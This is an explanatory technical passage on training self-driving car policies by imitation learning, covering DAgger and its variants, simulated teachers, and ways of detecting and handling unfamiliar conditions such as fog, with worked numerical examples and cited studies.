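Delay can also make steering unstable. A controller that removes 30% of the car's offset at each of ten decisions a second soon eliminates the offset if its information is current. If it acts on the offset from half a second ago, it keeps steering back after the car has crossed the centre, and the swings grow. A gentler controller that removes 10% per decision tolerates a delay of up to 1.5 seconds, but it takes longer to correct an error. A trained policy with delayed input can learn to predict how the car has moved since its last observation, but it can't predict a gust of wind or a pothole that came during that time.

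A self-driving car therefore usually follows only the beginning of each plan before its planner makes a new one. A separate controller corrects the car's position between plans, but only the planner or another safety system can respond to a new hazard. Replanning this often loses much, but not all, of the benefit that robots get from executing long chunks of actions. On Libero-90, Lazzati and colleagues found that a policy trained to predict 20 actions succeeded more often than one trained to predict a single action, even when the robot executed only the first action of each prediction.

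## Retraining on situations the model creates for itself

Developers can address compounding error directly by letting the policy drive, recording the situations it reaches, and labelling them with the correct actions. They then retrain on the enlarged dataset and repeat. Most of the difficulty is in the labelling, because someone has to decide how to steer a car that is already heading for the kerb.

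### DAgger

The standard method is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues published in 2011. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert drives, and a computer records the observations and actions.
2. Developers train a policy on all the data collected so far.
3. The policy drives.
4. The expert gives the right action for every situation the policy reached.
5. Developers add these examples to the data and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, they keep the policy that does best in validation.

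The expert can also make some of the decisions in step 3, with a probability $\beta$ that falls each round. This stops a poor early policy from filling the data with situations that later policies will never reach.

Behavior cloning minimizes the loss over the expert's situations. DAgger aims at the loss over the policy's own:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_\theta}}\bigl[\ell\bigl(\pi^*(s),\, f(s,\theta)\bigr)\bigr]$$

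Here $d_{\pi_\theta}$ is the distribution of situations that the policy with parameters $\theta$ reaches. Changing $\theta$ also changes this distribution, so ordinary training can't minimize the expression directly. DAgger avoids the problem by training on the situations from earlier rounds and then collecting new ones.

The guarantee for cloning grows with $H^2$, where $H$ is the number of decisions in a drive. For DAgger it can grow with $H$. To see why, suppose the policy makes the first $t$ decisions and the expert makes the rest. With $t=0$ the cost is the expert's, and with $t=H$ it is the policy's. Moving the handover one decision later matters only if the policy chooses a different action at that decision. The extra cost is then at most $u$, the price of one mistake that the expert goes on to repair. Adding up all $H$ moves gives

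$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \sum_{t=1}^{H} u\,\varepsilon_t = J(\pi^*) + uH\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance of a different action at decision $t$, in the situations the policy reaches, and $\varepsilon$ is the average. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, $u$ is as large as $H$ and the $H^2$ comes back.

The remaining task is to make $\varepsilon$ small in the policy's own situations. In each round, the policy is fitted to the earlier data as well as possible and then encounters new situations. Those it handles badly are added to the data. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an error close to $\varepsilon_N$, the error of the best single policy on the data from all $N$ rounds.

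The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning one with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which a neural network's loss doesn't have. It also requires on the order of $uH$ rounds. For one minute of lane keeping, with $u=20$ and $H=600$, that is 12,000 rounds before constant factors, while the racing-game test described next used only 20 rounds.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a linear model that steered a kart five times a second on a track floating in space. A person supplied the labels, about 1,000 for each lap. A cloned policy kept falling off no matter how many laps the person recorded, because the laps were all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Training and testing used the same track, so the experiment tested recovery from mistakes but not driving on new roads.

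### One round for the lane-keeping car

Suppose the driver steers −2 degrees per metre of offset, with random variations of up to 0.3 degrees, and stays within 10 centimetres of the lane's centre. At offsets of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 metres, the recorded angles are 0, 0.1 and 0.1 degrees. The variations almost completely obscure the driver's corrections, so the one-parameter controller that best fits the data has $w=0.5$. This controller's mean squared error is only 0.005, but it steers away from the centre.

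When this controller drives, the car drifts right and passes through offsets of 0.3, 0.6 and 1 metre before someone stops it. The driver labels these situations with −0.5, −1.3 and −2 degrees. The best fit to all six examples is

$$w = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{0.01 - 0.15 - 0.78 - 2}{0.02 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 1} \approx -1.99$$

The new controller steers almost exactly as the driver would, but its mean squared error on the three original recordings has risen from 0.005 to 0.046. A developer who compared the two controllers on ordinary driving data would therefore wrongly keep the old one.

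### People label badly when they are not driving

In step 4, the driver had to give the right angle for a car that was leaving its lane under the policy's control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* why people do this badly. A driver normally turns the wheel, feels the car respond and adjusts. If the policy has full control, turning the wheel has no effect. If control switches at random between the driver and the policy, the car seems to respond late, and the driver may overcorrect. The procedure is also dangerous in a real car, because a half-trained policy is driving it.

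In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy drives until the human judges the situation unsafe. The human then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control with a button. The computer records labels only while the human is driving.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres. The policy received distances, speed and heading instead of images. All methods began with 10,000 labels from ordinary driving and added 2,000 in each of five rounds, except that HG-DAgger added fewer in its last round, when the policy needed little help. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger, whose results became unstable in the later rounds as the policy took more control. The researchers suspect that the human's labels had got worse.

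Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies in a real car among simulated obstacles. Over about a kilometre, the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. They caution that this is too little driving for firm conclusions.

The method depends on a person noticing danger quickly. It also records nothing before the takeover, so if the person reacts late, the data show how to recover from a dangerous position but not how to avoid drifting into one.

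### Disturbing the expert instead

In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) leave the expert in control throughout, so an untrained policy never drives, and add random noise to the expert's commands. The expert has to correct the resulting errors, and the computer records the intended action, without the noise, as the label.

The noise should resemble the policy's own errors. For a single action such as steering, DART first measures the policy's mean squared error against the expert,

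$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\hat\pi(s_t) - \pi^*(s_t)\bigr)^2$$

and uses it, multiplied by a chosen factor, as the variance of the noise in the next batch of demonstrations. If the policy's typical error is half a degree and the factor is 3, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87 degrees. The factor allows for larger errors once the policy drives by itself.

In simulated walking tasks, DART matched DAgger. On the hardest task, which used a humanoid, the noise lowered the expert's reward by 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert. Four people then taught a real robot arm to reach a bottle behind other objects. With 40 demonstrations each, success rose from 49% for plain cloning to 79% with a noise factor of 3, but only to 72% with a factor of 6, perhaps because so much noise disturbed the demonstrators. None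 of these tests involved cars. A program that jerks the steering wheel should also run only on a closed track or in a simulator.

### Shifted camera views

Pomerleau's ALVINN and NVIDIA's DAVE-2 obtained recovery data without disturbing anybody, by shifting the camera image and calculating a new label. The calculation can be simple. A car with its axles $L$ metres apart that is $y$ metres off-centre, but pointing straight along the road, gets back within a distance $s$ if it steers by about

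$$\delta \approx \frac{2Ly}{s^2}$$

radians towards the centre. For an offset of half a metre, axles 2.7 metres apart, and two seconds at 10 m/s, that is 0.39 degrees. The car would reach the centre at an angle, so the training data also need rotated views that show how to straighten up.

These examples take almost no effort to make, but the developers choose the errors in advance, and the policy may make different ones. The images are also imperfect, because moving a whole image sideways shifts a distant house as much as a nearby lane line. If the camera really moved sideways, the house would hardly shift in the image. ChauffeurNet's altered paths avoided this problem because its input was a drawing.

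### A map program as teacher

In simulation, a program can act as the teacher and supply the answers. It knows the exact position of the car, the lanes and every other vehicle, it can run indefinitely, and crashes hurt nobody. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such a teacher to produce the retrained openpilot model from the turn tests described earlier. Their policy also came third in a 2026 driving competition on AlpaSim.

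The shipped model could keep its lane and follow a vehicle but couldn't turn at junctions. The researchers left the image-processing part unchanged, added inputs for the route and the car's own motion, and trained 5% of the parameters. They began with about 103,000 frames of human driving. They also included versions of about 70,000 of these frames with the viewpoint turned or shifted by up to a metre, and used the human's path as the label.

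The researchers then collected data in five rounds, one using 1,031 nuPlan scenes and four using 719 AlpaSim scenes. In each round, they trained the policy from the released parameters on all the data collected so far, let it drive every scene once, and kept the situations before its first failure.

In three of the rounds, the teacher drew a path back to the line that the human had kept in the lane. The path took 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds, whichever was the shortest that kept sideways acceleration within 4 m/s². For example, a car 3 metres off-centre on a straight road, with the right heading, would need about 4.3 m/s² to return smoothly in 2 seconds and 2.8 m/s² in 2.5 seconds, so the teacher would choose 2.5 seconds. The teacher gave no path if the car was more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off. Its paths never included slowing down. These rounds produced 273,000 "self-correction" examples. The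 other two rounds produced 41,000 examples with no path, only penalties for coming too close to something.

The loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}} + 3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} + 30\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} + \lambda_b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{body}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}}$ is a Huber loss on the eight planned positions and headings, compared with the human's or the teacher's path. It tolerates larger errors further ahead.
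- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$ compares the plan with the shipped model's plan on human frames with the new inputs switched off, to preserve the old skills.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$ keeps the model's other outputs close to the shipped ones, above all its estimate of the vehicle ahead.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{body}}$ is $\max(0,\,0.3-d)$, where $d$ is the gap in metres between the planned car and a road edge or another road user. Its weight $\lambda_b$ is 30 on situations from the policy's own driving and 10 on human frames. A gap of 10 centimetres therefore costs 0.2 before weighting and 6 or 2 after it.

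The last part can move a plan sideways but can't shorten it, so the policy can't reduce the penalty by stopping. The final training run took about one hour on a single graphics processor, and the whole process took about 36 hours.

### The hand-written speed rule

The policy doesn't control the car's speed alone. A rule takes the path from the plan and sets the target speed to the lowest of three values:

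$$v^* = \min\bigl(v_{\text{set}},\; v_{\text{curve}},\; v_{\text{lead}}\bigr), \qquad v_{\text{curve}} = \sqrt{a_{\text{lat}}/\kappa}$$

The set speed $v_{\text{set}}$ is the higher of the car's speed when the policy took control and the speed the policy plans for 2 to 4 seconds ahead. The curve speed keeps the sideways acceleration below $a_{\text{lat}}$ on a bend of curvature $\kappa$. For instance, a limit of 2 m/s² allows 6.3 m/s on a bend with a radius of 20 metres. The last value, $v_{\text{lead}}$, comes from openpilot's controller for following another vehicle.

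Gao and colleagues tested the system on 433 AlpaSim scenes that they hadn't used for training. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres from the route, and otherwise up to 1 for its progress. With the speed rule in place, the shipped model scored 0.377, the version trained only on human drives 0.766, and the final policy 0.907. The researchers then removed one part at a time:

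| Part removed from the final training or the car | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Self-correction examples | −0.117 |
| Shifted and turned views | −0.063 |
| Memory of the route | −0.042 |
| Speed limit from the vehicle ahead | −0.150 |
| Speed rule, with the planned speeds used instead | −0.116 |
| Examples without a path | −0.008 |
| Clearance penalty on those examples | −0.007 |
| Examples that preserve the old skills | −0.005 |

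The last three changes are too small to distinguish from chance. But the clearance penalty did help an earlier policy that had no teacher. The examples without a path raised that policy's score by 0.111, and most of the gain disappeared without the penalty. The penalty seems to help mainly where nobody supplies the right path.

Without the limit from the vehicle ahead, front collisions that were the car's fault rose from 15 to 76 of the 433 scenes. This version also lacked two rules written for the competition, but those made little difference by themselves. The figure exaggerates how badly the policy brakes, because the set speed never falls below the speed at the start. Without the limit, the policy's plans to slow down behind a lorry therefore have no effect, except in bends. Still, using the planned speeds also lowered the score by 0.116, and front collisions stayed between 12 and 18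 scenes whatever was changed in the training. The retraining had improved steering and left braking to the old controller. Since the teacher's targets never included slowing down, the experiment can't show whether a policy could learn to brake this way.

The policy's pace rules may have caused some collisions. In 31 of the 35 front collisions for which the researchers knew the human's timing, the policy reached the collision point before the human did, by a median of 2 seconds.

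### More imitation, lower error, more failures

Gao and colleagues also tried imitating the human drives for longer before collecting any new situations. The resulting policy had the smallest open-loop error in the comparison, but it also added the most at-fault failures, with 18 more scenes in which the car caused a collision or left the road. The overall score didn't change measurably. Most of these side experiments used a single training run, so the exact number deserves little weight, but the lower error clearly didn't make the car safer.

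Directly imitating the human drives from the simulated training scenes was worse still and lowered the score by 0.071. Using the human's path as the steering target in the policy's own situations didn't measurably change the score but added at-fault failures. The recording shows what the driver did from a different position and at a different moment than the policy's. If the policy arrives two seconds early, the gap in traffic that the human used may not have opened yet.

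The researchers used the same 433 scenes to help choose their method, so 0.907 is probably somewhat optimistic. The competition ranking is the better independent check because it is based on hidden scenes.

### Does it learn to turn?

In the LaWanle study, Gao and colleagues measured the share of turns that one policy passed at successive stages of training. On AlpaSim, this rate rose from 19% for the shipped model to 51% after training on human drives and 76% after training on situations the model had created itself. It also rose from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, two simulators that supplied no training rollouts. Without the self-correction examples, the final policy's pass rate was 9 to 15 percentage points lower on each simulator. Removing the speed rule lowered the AlpaSim score but had no measurable effect on the pass rate for turns.

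Failed turns often began with a small heading error inside the junction, so the researchers trained the policy on such errors. They pushed the car off its line at junctions, by up to 2 degrees or 0.875 metres inside them, and had the teacher label the way back. After further training on about 9,000 of these situations, the policy completed 23 of 27 turns in which they pushed the car. A control version, trained for equally long without the new data, completed 14.

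The recovery data did not improve performance on ordinary turns in any of the three simulators, and on HUGSIM the policy's pass rate was 17 percentage points lower than the control's. The policy had learned to rely on the route input to find its way back. When the researchers moved the route sideways by 1.75 metres, the planned path shifted by 38% of that distance, compared with 17% for the control. Odyssey's routes often lie outside the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the policy had driven cleanly before, it now drove only 2 cleanly, but it drove 11 cleanly when given an accurate route.

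Gao and colleagues then falsified the route during training so that the policy couldn't depend on it. They tried two versions of this, each with three seeds, and the resulting policies passed 8 and 9 points more of Odyssey's turns than the policies they started from. A control trained for the same number of steps with no new data achieved most of the same gain.

Artificial errors can help, as the shifted views in *Lao Siji* did. Those views covered every kind of human driving, while the pushes added more corrections at junctions to a policy that already had 273,000 of its own. The recovery data came mostly from single training runs, and another model might respond differently.

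### Teachers without a hand-written path

A teacher with access to the full map can also produce labels that the policy can't infer from its camera image, for example when the teacher steers around a cyclist hidden behind a van. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) therefore limits the teacher's field of view to the policy's, and simulates the teacher's output before using it as a label. It improved the SimLingo model in closed-loop tests, but it needs the CARLA simulator, so developers can't apply it directly to real recordings.

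Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025), in *RoaD*, use no separate teacher. The policy proposes several paths in simulation, the program follows the one closest to what the human did in the same scene, and the resulting drive becomes training data. This requires a policy that can propose alternatives, a human recording of every scene and a simulator that produces images. They report that the method needs orders of magnitude less data than reinforcement learning. A forerunner, *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2025), reduced a planner's collisions by 25.7% and its departures from the road by 33.9%. Because the human's path guides every choice, the training data from such methods includes little of what happens when the policy strays far from that path.

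Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, train a teacher by reinforcement learning. The teacher receives the map and the other vehicles as boxes, so its simulator needs no images and runs cheaply. At each moment it receives

$$r_t = \mathbb{1}_{\text{lane}}\,\Delta RC_t + w_g\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{goal}} - w_c\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{collision}} - w_o\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{off-road}}$$

where $\Delta RC_t$ is new progress along the route, which counts only while the car is properly in a lane. Each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the $w$'s are fixed weights. A collision doesn't end the drive, so the teacher also learns to recover. The camera policy then drives in AlpaSim. From each position it reaches, the teacher drives on for a few seconds in the cheap simulator, and its path becomes the label. Unlike the original DAgger, OPTED trains only on recent drives.

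Da Col and colleagues compared the methods on 441 scenes with two camera-based planners, LTFv6 and VaVAM:

| Training | LTFv6: score / at-fault collisions / open-loop error | VaVAM: score / at-fault collisions / open-loop error |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 26.5 / 10.2% / 4.34 m | 3.9 / 18.6% / 6.78 m |
| More cloning | 12.8 / 26.0% / 0.60 m | 25.2 / 12.8% / 4.43 m |
| RoaD with recovery | 32.9 / 17.1% / 0.75 m | 30.7 / 11.0% / 4.92 m |
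| OPTED | 41.8 / 23.4% / 1.67 m | 37.1 / 13.5% / 6.20 m |

LTFv6 had its lowest open-loop error and its lowest score after more cloning. OPTED had the highest score for both planners. Its gain for VaVAM was a factor of 9.5, but this came mostly from training on this kind of scene at all, since the gain over more cloning was a factor of 1.5. RoaD had fewer at-fault collisions than OPTED with both planners, and OPTED more than doubled LTFv6's collisions compared with the released version. Some of that increase may have come from the car staying on its route longer and meeting more traffic, since the distance between infractions rose from 0.23 to 0.43 km.

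### Reinforcement learning after cloning

Developers can also apply reinforcement learning to the cloned policy, as Tesla and Waymo say they do. This requires no teacher but a very large number of attempts. It works well in simulation for policies that receive maps and boxes. Da Col and colleagues cite systems that trained on billions of interactions and had fewer infractions than human drivers. A camera policy needs a rendered image for every attempt, and they write that nobody has yet demonstrated such training at the scale that better-than-human driving would require.

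According to Gao and colleagues, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1 avoid the rendering by rewarding single plans from recorded positions. This takes much less computation, but the policy is still never trained on the results of its own mistakes.

To compare OPTED fairly with reinforcement learning, Da Col and colleagues used policies without cameras, which they could train with reinforcement learning until performance stopped improving. OPTED reached the same driving performance with about a thousandth of the simulated interactions and stayed closer to human driving. That count appears to include only the policy's retraining, not the training of its teacher, which also used reinforcement learning.

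Designing the reward takes as much care as labeling does. The original reward in the teacher's simulator was positive only if the car reached its goal, which encouraged fast driving. Da Col and colleagues had to add the term for progress within a lane to get a teacher that drove smoothly and at a human speed.

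## Handling conditions absent from the training data

Retraining a policy on data from its own driving adds only examples of situations that come up during those drives. If every round takes place in clear weather, the policy gets no examples of fog, however many rounds the developers run. Developers cannot record everything a car may meet, so they also need other ways to handle conditions missing from the data.

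### Kinds of unfamiliar conditions

Fog, glare and dust change the whole image, so a model may fail on ordinary roads and traffic that it could handle in clear conditions. In other cases the image is clear but contains an object that never appeared in the training recordings, such as a sofa in the lane. *ExceptionDrive* used edited images to show that current planners often fail to respond to such hazards.

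Other road users can also behave in ways that the recordings don't include. A car reversing along a motorway looks normal in a single image, and only its movement is unusual. A scene can also combine familiar objects in a new way. The recordings may include cones, flares and parked police cars, but not all of them together across a closed motorway at night. A Tesla drove through a closure like this in California on 13 October 2026 and seriously injured two officers in a patrol car, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

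Some combinations of driving conditions will inevitably be missing from the training data because there are so many possible combinations. Eight kinds of weather, ten kinds of road, twelve manoeuvres and fifteen types of nearby road user already give 14,400 combinations, and most scenes contain more than one other road user.

### Why the training loss gives no warning

Suppose the lane-keeping controller gets a second input, $f$, which measures fog from 0 to 1:

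$$p = wx + vf$$

If the developers recorded only clear weather, $f$ is 0 in every example. With $e_j$ as the steering error in example $j$, the slope of the mean squared error with respect to $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{2}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e_j f_j = 0$$

Gradient descent never changes $v$, the weight on the fog input, because that input is zero throughout the training data, which comes from clear days. If $v$ starts at 3, the controller steers an extra 3 degrees to the right in thick fog, wherever the car is in the lane. The loss is the same as with $v=0$, both on the training data and on held-out data from the same clear days, so measuring it doesn't expose the error. Weight decay would pull $v$ towards zero, but the controller would then steer in fog as it does in clear air, which works only if the measured lane offset is still correct.

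Many patterns of pixel values never occur in the training data of a neural network that takes camera images as input, and the loss does not directly constrain the network's output for them. Fog can produce such patterns, although no single input represents it.

Nor does a high probability mean that the input is familiar. Suppose a simple model judges whether the lane ahead is clear from the brightness $b$ of that part of the image, and outputs

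$$q_{\text{clear}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(b-0.45)}}$$

In the recordings, the road has a brightness of about 0.6 and the vehicles, all dark, about 0.3. The model gives the road a 95% probability of being clear and the vehicles 5%. Then a white lorry with a brightness of 0.9 blocks the lane, and the model gives it a 99.99% probability of being clear road. This happens because the formula increases the probability with brightness, and the lorry is brighter than any road surface in the recordings. Large networks are less crude, but their outputs can also become extreme for inputs far from the training data.

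Delavari and colleagues point out that a steering model trained on squared error outputs a single number with no measure of confidence.

### Limiting where and when the car drives

The simplest approach is to keep the car out of unfamiliar conditions. Developers define an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work, and they program the software not to start outside it. A shuttle might drive only on 12 mapped streets, in daylight, at up to 40 km/h.

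There is good evidence that driving models do better in familiar conditions. For example, in the 2019 CARLA study by Codevilla and colleagues, success rates were lower in a new town and new weather.

Limits on the conditions in which a car may drive itself are harder to enforce during a drive than to define. A car can use a map to check that it is on a permitted road, but the map won't show whether that road is foggy, so the system also needs a way to recognize fog. Defining the limits still takes care because conditions that reduce visibility differ in how well a car can compensate for them. A wiper can clear rain from a camera and headlights help in darkness, but neither removes fog.

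Some developers set few limits on operating conditions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has asked Tesla whether some of its public claims are accurate. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla wrote that FSD (Supervised) "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions".

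### Detection by disagreement

Developers can train several models on the same recordings with different starting weights and compare their outputs as the car drives. Because all the models fit the recordings, they give similar outputs on familiar input, but their outputs may differ on unfamiliar input. For example, five copies of the foggy-weather controller might start with $v$ at 3, −1, 0.5, −2 and 1. They all steer the same way in clear weather, but in thick fog their outputs have a standard deviation of 1.7 degrees. A program can raise an alarm when the standard deviation exceeds a threshold.

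The method fails if the models make the same mistake. With enough weight decay, all five copies would have $v$ near zero and agree in the fog. Models trained on the same data may also share a shortcut, such as relying on the dashboard light to decide when to brake. Running five large networks also takes about five times as much computation as running one.

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) built a well-known driving system on this idea in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* Each of their models gave a probability density to every possible path, which says how likely an expert would be to drive it. When the models disagreed about a path, the scene was probably unfamiliar. One version of the planner then chose the path with the best worst score:

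$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y}\; \min_{k}\; \log q_k(y \mid x)$$

Here $q_k(y\mid x)$ is the density that model $k$ gives to path $y$ in scene $x$. Suppose three models give one path densities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.15, and all three give another path 0.3. The first path has the higher average density and the higher average log density, but the rule chooses the second because its lowest density is higher.

In CARLA tests on scenes unlike the training town, including roundabouts and hills, the planner detected and recovered from some of the shifts and did better than earlier planners that relied on a single model. A further version requested expert input when its models' outputs differed too much, then updated the models on the answer. These updates helped it adapt to new scenes, but they also changed the parameters during use, so nobody could have tested the exact model that was controlling the car.

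### Scores for unfamiliar images

Another approach is to measure how common an input is in the training data. The density of camera images is hard to estimate directly, so developers often use a substitute. In *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving* (2018), Amini, Schwarting and colleagues trained a network to compress each 66-by-200-pixel image into 25 numbers, one of which was also the steering output, and then rebuild the image from them. A network trained this way should rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly.

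For each new image, a program draws 20 slightly different sets of compressed numbers and rebuilds the image from each. The novelty score is

$$D = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{|x_p-\bar x_p|}{s_p}$$

where $P$ is the number of pixels, $x_p$ is the value of a pixel, and $\bar x_p$ and $s_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of its 20 rebuilt values. If a pixel is 0.8 and the rebuilt values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it contributes 3.

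Amini and colleagues report that the score detected over 97% of frames from a time of day absent from the training data, and every camera malfunction in their recordings. These changes are large and affect the whole image. A person on a motorway might cover 100 of the 13,200 pixels, and even if each of those pixels scored 5 points higher than usual, the average would rise by only 0.04. Fog can lower such a score, because a flat grey area contains little detail to reconstruct incorrectly, and a reversing car may not change the score at all.

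The 2025 steering network by Delavari and colleagues uses a signal that takes less computation, the probabilities it assigns to its steering ranges. A program treats widely spread probabilities as a sign of uncertainty. The paper mentions handing control to a person as a possible response, but its algorithm never does so. When the network is least certain, with no range given a probability of at least 0.5 and the probabilities spread widely enough, the car follows the original steering value without correction. The network trained only on CARLA images of clear weather at noon, so even its probabilities may be misleading in fog.

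### The price of an alarm

Any detector needs a threshold, and even a low false-alarm rate per frame can produce frequent false alarms. At 10 frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. If 0.1% of ordinary frames cause an alarm, the car will have 36 false alarms an hour.

Raising the threshold costs missed cases. Suppose ordinary frames have an average novelty score of 0 and foggy frames an average of 4, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1:

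| Threshold | False alarms per hour | Foggy frames missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 36 | 18% |
| 4.03 | 1 | 51% |

Cutting false alarms to one an hour means missing half of the foggy frames. Developers can instead require several alarms in a row before the system responds. This works well against brief random errors but less well when the cause lasts, such as flickering shadows under a row of trees. It also delays the response, and at 100 km/h the car travels about 8 metres in three frames.

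The right threshold depends on what an alarm does. A driver might tolerate 36 small yellow symbols an hour, but not 36 sudden braking manoeuvres, which could cause crashes. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked Tesla why it did this and how it affected drivers' reactions. The agency has also asked about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, with counts of correct, false and missed detections.

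### Conformal prediction

Developers can put a margin of error around each prediction instead of using an alarm. Conformal prediction calculates the margin from past errors and gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's accuracy.

Suppose a model predicts where the car ahead will be in two seconds. Developers run it on 99 recorded cases that it didn't train on, called calibration cases, and sort the errors by size. For a 90% guarantee they take the error at position

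$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration cases, $\alpha$ is the accepted share of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 90th smallest error is 1.35 metres, the planner treats the whole area within 1.35 metres of the predicted position as possibly occupied.

If a new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the smallest 90 of the 100 errors, in which case it can't exceed the 90th smallest calibration error.

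The proof assumes that the new case resembles the calibration cases. If errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1.5 metres in clear weather and between 0 and 3 metres in fog, a margin of 1.35 metres covers 90% of the errors in clear weather but only 45% in fog, where the software would still display "90%".

Adding fog to the calibration data doesn't ensure that the margin holds in fog, because the guarantee is an average over all cases. If 5% of cases are foggy, the margin could cover 94.7% of the clear cases and none of the foggy ones, and overall coverage would still be 90%. Developers can calibrate separately for fog, but then they need enough foggy recordings and a reliable way to detect fog.

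A 90% guarantee is also weak for driving. At ten predictions a second, about 60 a minute fall outside the margin, and they may all come in a row. If the 90% margin is calibrated on 99 cases, the true coverage also varies by about 3 percentage points from one calibration set to another. A 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 calibration cases, which should come from many drives. With exactly 999, the margin equals the largest error in the calibration set.

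Some versions widen the margin after each miss and narrow it after each success. This can keep the long-run share of misses close to the target even as conditions change, but the margin widens only after a prediction has been wrong.

### Rules that limit the plan

A hand-written rule can reject a dangerous plan without a check for whether the scene is familiar. It might prevent the car from coming within a metre of a pedestrian or cornering too fast, whatever the network outputs. Waymo's cars have a layer of such rules, and Lao Siji's speed rule slows the car behind other vehicles.

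A rule check can make a car safer but less useful, as the CARLA test of *AutoAgent0* showed. A more serious weakness is that the rule depends on accurate information about what is on the road. If fog hides a stopped car from the cameras, the recognition model reports an empty lane and the plan passes the check. A separate sensor helps because it may still detect the car. According to Associated Press (2026), Tesla relies on cameras alone, while others add lidar, which measures distances with laser light. However, dense fog and dust can also weaken lidar, and the software must handle conflicting sensor readings.

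### Slowing, handing over and stopping

Once the system has detected a problem, it has to do something about it. Slowing down is usually the best start. A car should be able to stop within the distance $d$ that its sensors can cover, so its speed $v$ must satisfy

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

where $t$ is the reaction time and $a$ is the braking rate. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², a car that can see 40 metres may drive at up to 69 km/h. If fog cuts the distance to 20 metres, the limit falls to 46 km/h. The system can apply this rule without recognizing any particular hazard, but it has to estimate how far it can see, and an estimate learned in clear weather may itself be wrong in fog.

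A car that hands control to its driver in poor visibility must alert the driver when visibility drops, before its cameras detect a hazard. Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h when its cameras detect a stationary vehicle 50 metres ahead. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 48 metres even with no delay, so a driver who needs two seconds to look up and react would hit the vehicle before touching the brake.

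It also needs an attentive driver. Tesla uses a cabin camera to check this, but Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, the monitoring doesn't activate in poor lighting or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Low sun can therefore affect both safeguards at once, because it can dazzle the outside cameras and give the driver a reason to put on sunglasses.

A driverless car has nobody to hand control to, so it must find a place to stop. Stopping in a live lane in fog risks a collision from behind, but to pull over, the car must find the edge of the road with sensors impaired by the fog. The best response depends on the road, and developers need to test it as carefully as they test ordinary driving.

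### Proving what a network will do

All the defences described so far operate while the car drives. Formal verification checks a network beforehand and can prove that a property holds for every input in a chosen range, including inputs nobody has recorded.

After one update, the two-unit lane-keeping network from the discussion of backpropagation steers at $-0.92x$ when the offset $x$ is positive and at $-0.5x$ when it is negative. In both cases the steering has the opposite sign to the offset, so the network never steers away from the lane centre. This proof covers infinitely many offsets, which no number of test drives could do.

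Each $\max(0, z)$ unit is either on or off, and the whole network is a linear formula for any fixed pattern of on and off units. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2\times10^{90}$, so a program can't check them one by one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced a practical alternative in *Reluplex*. Their program searches for an input that breaks the required property. It first solves the linear equations while ignoring the rule that each unit must output $\max(0,z)$, then repairs the units that violate this rule. It considers the on and off cases separately only for units it fails to repair. If the program rules out every input that could break the property, the property holds, barring rounding errors in the calculation. If it finds such an input, developers have a concrete example of the fault.

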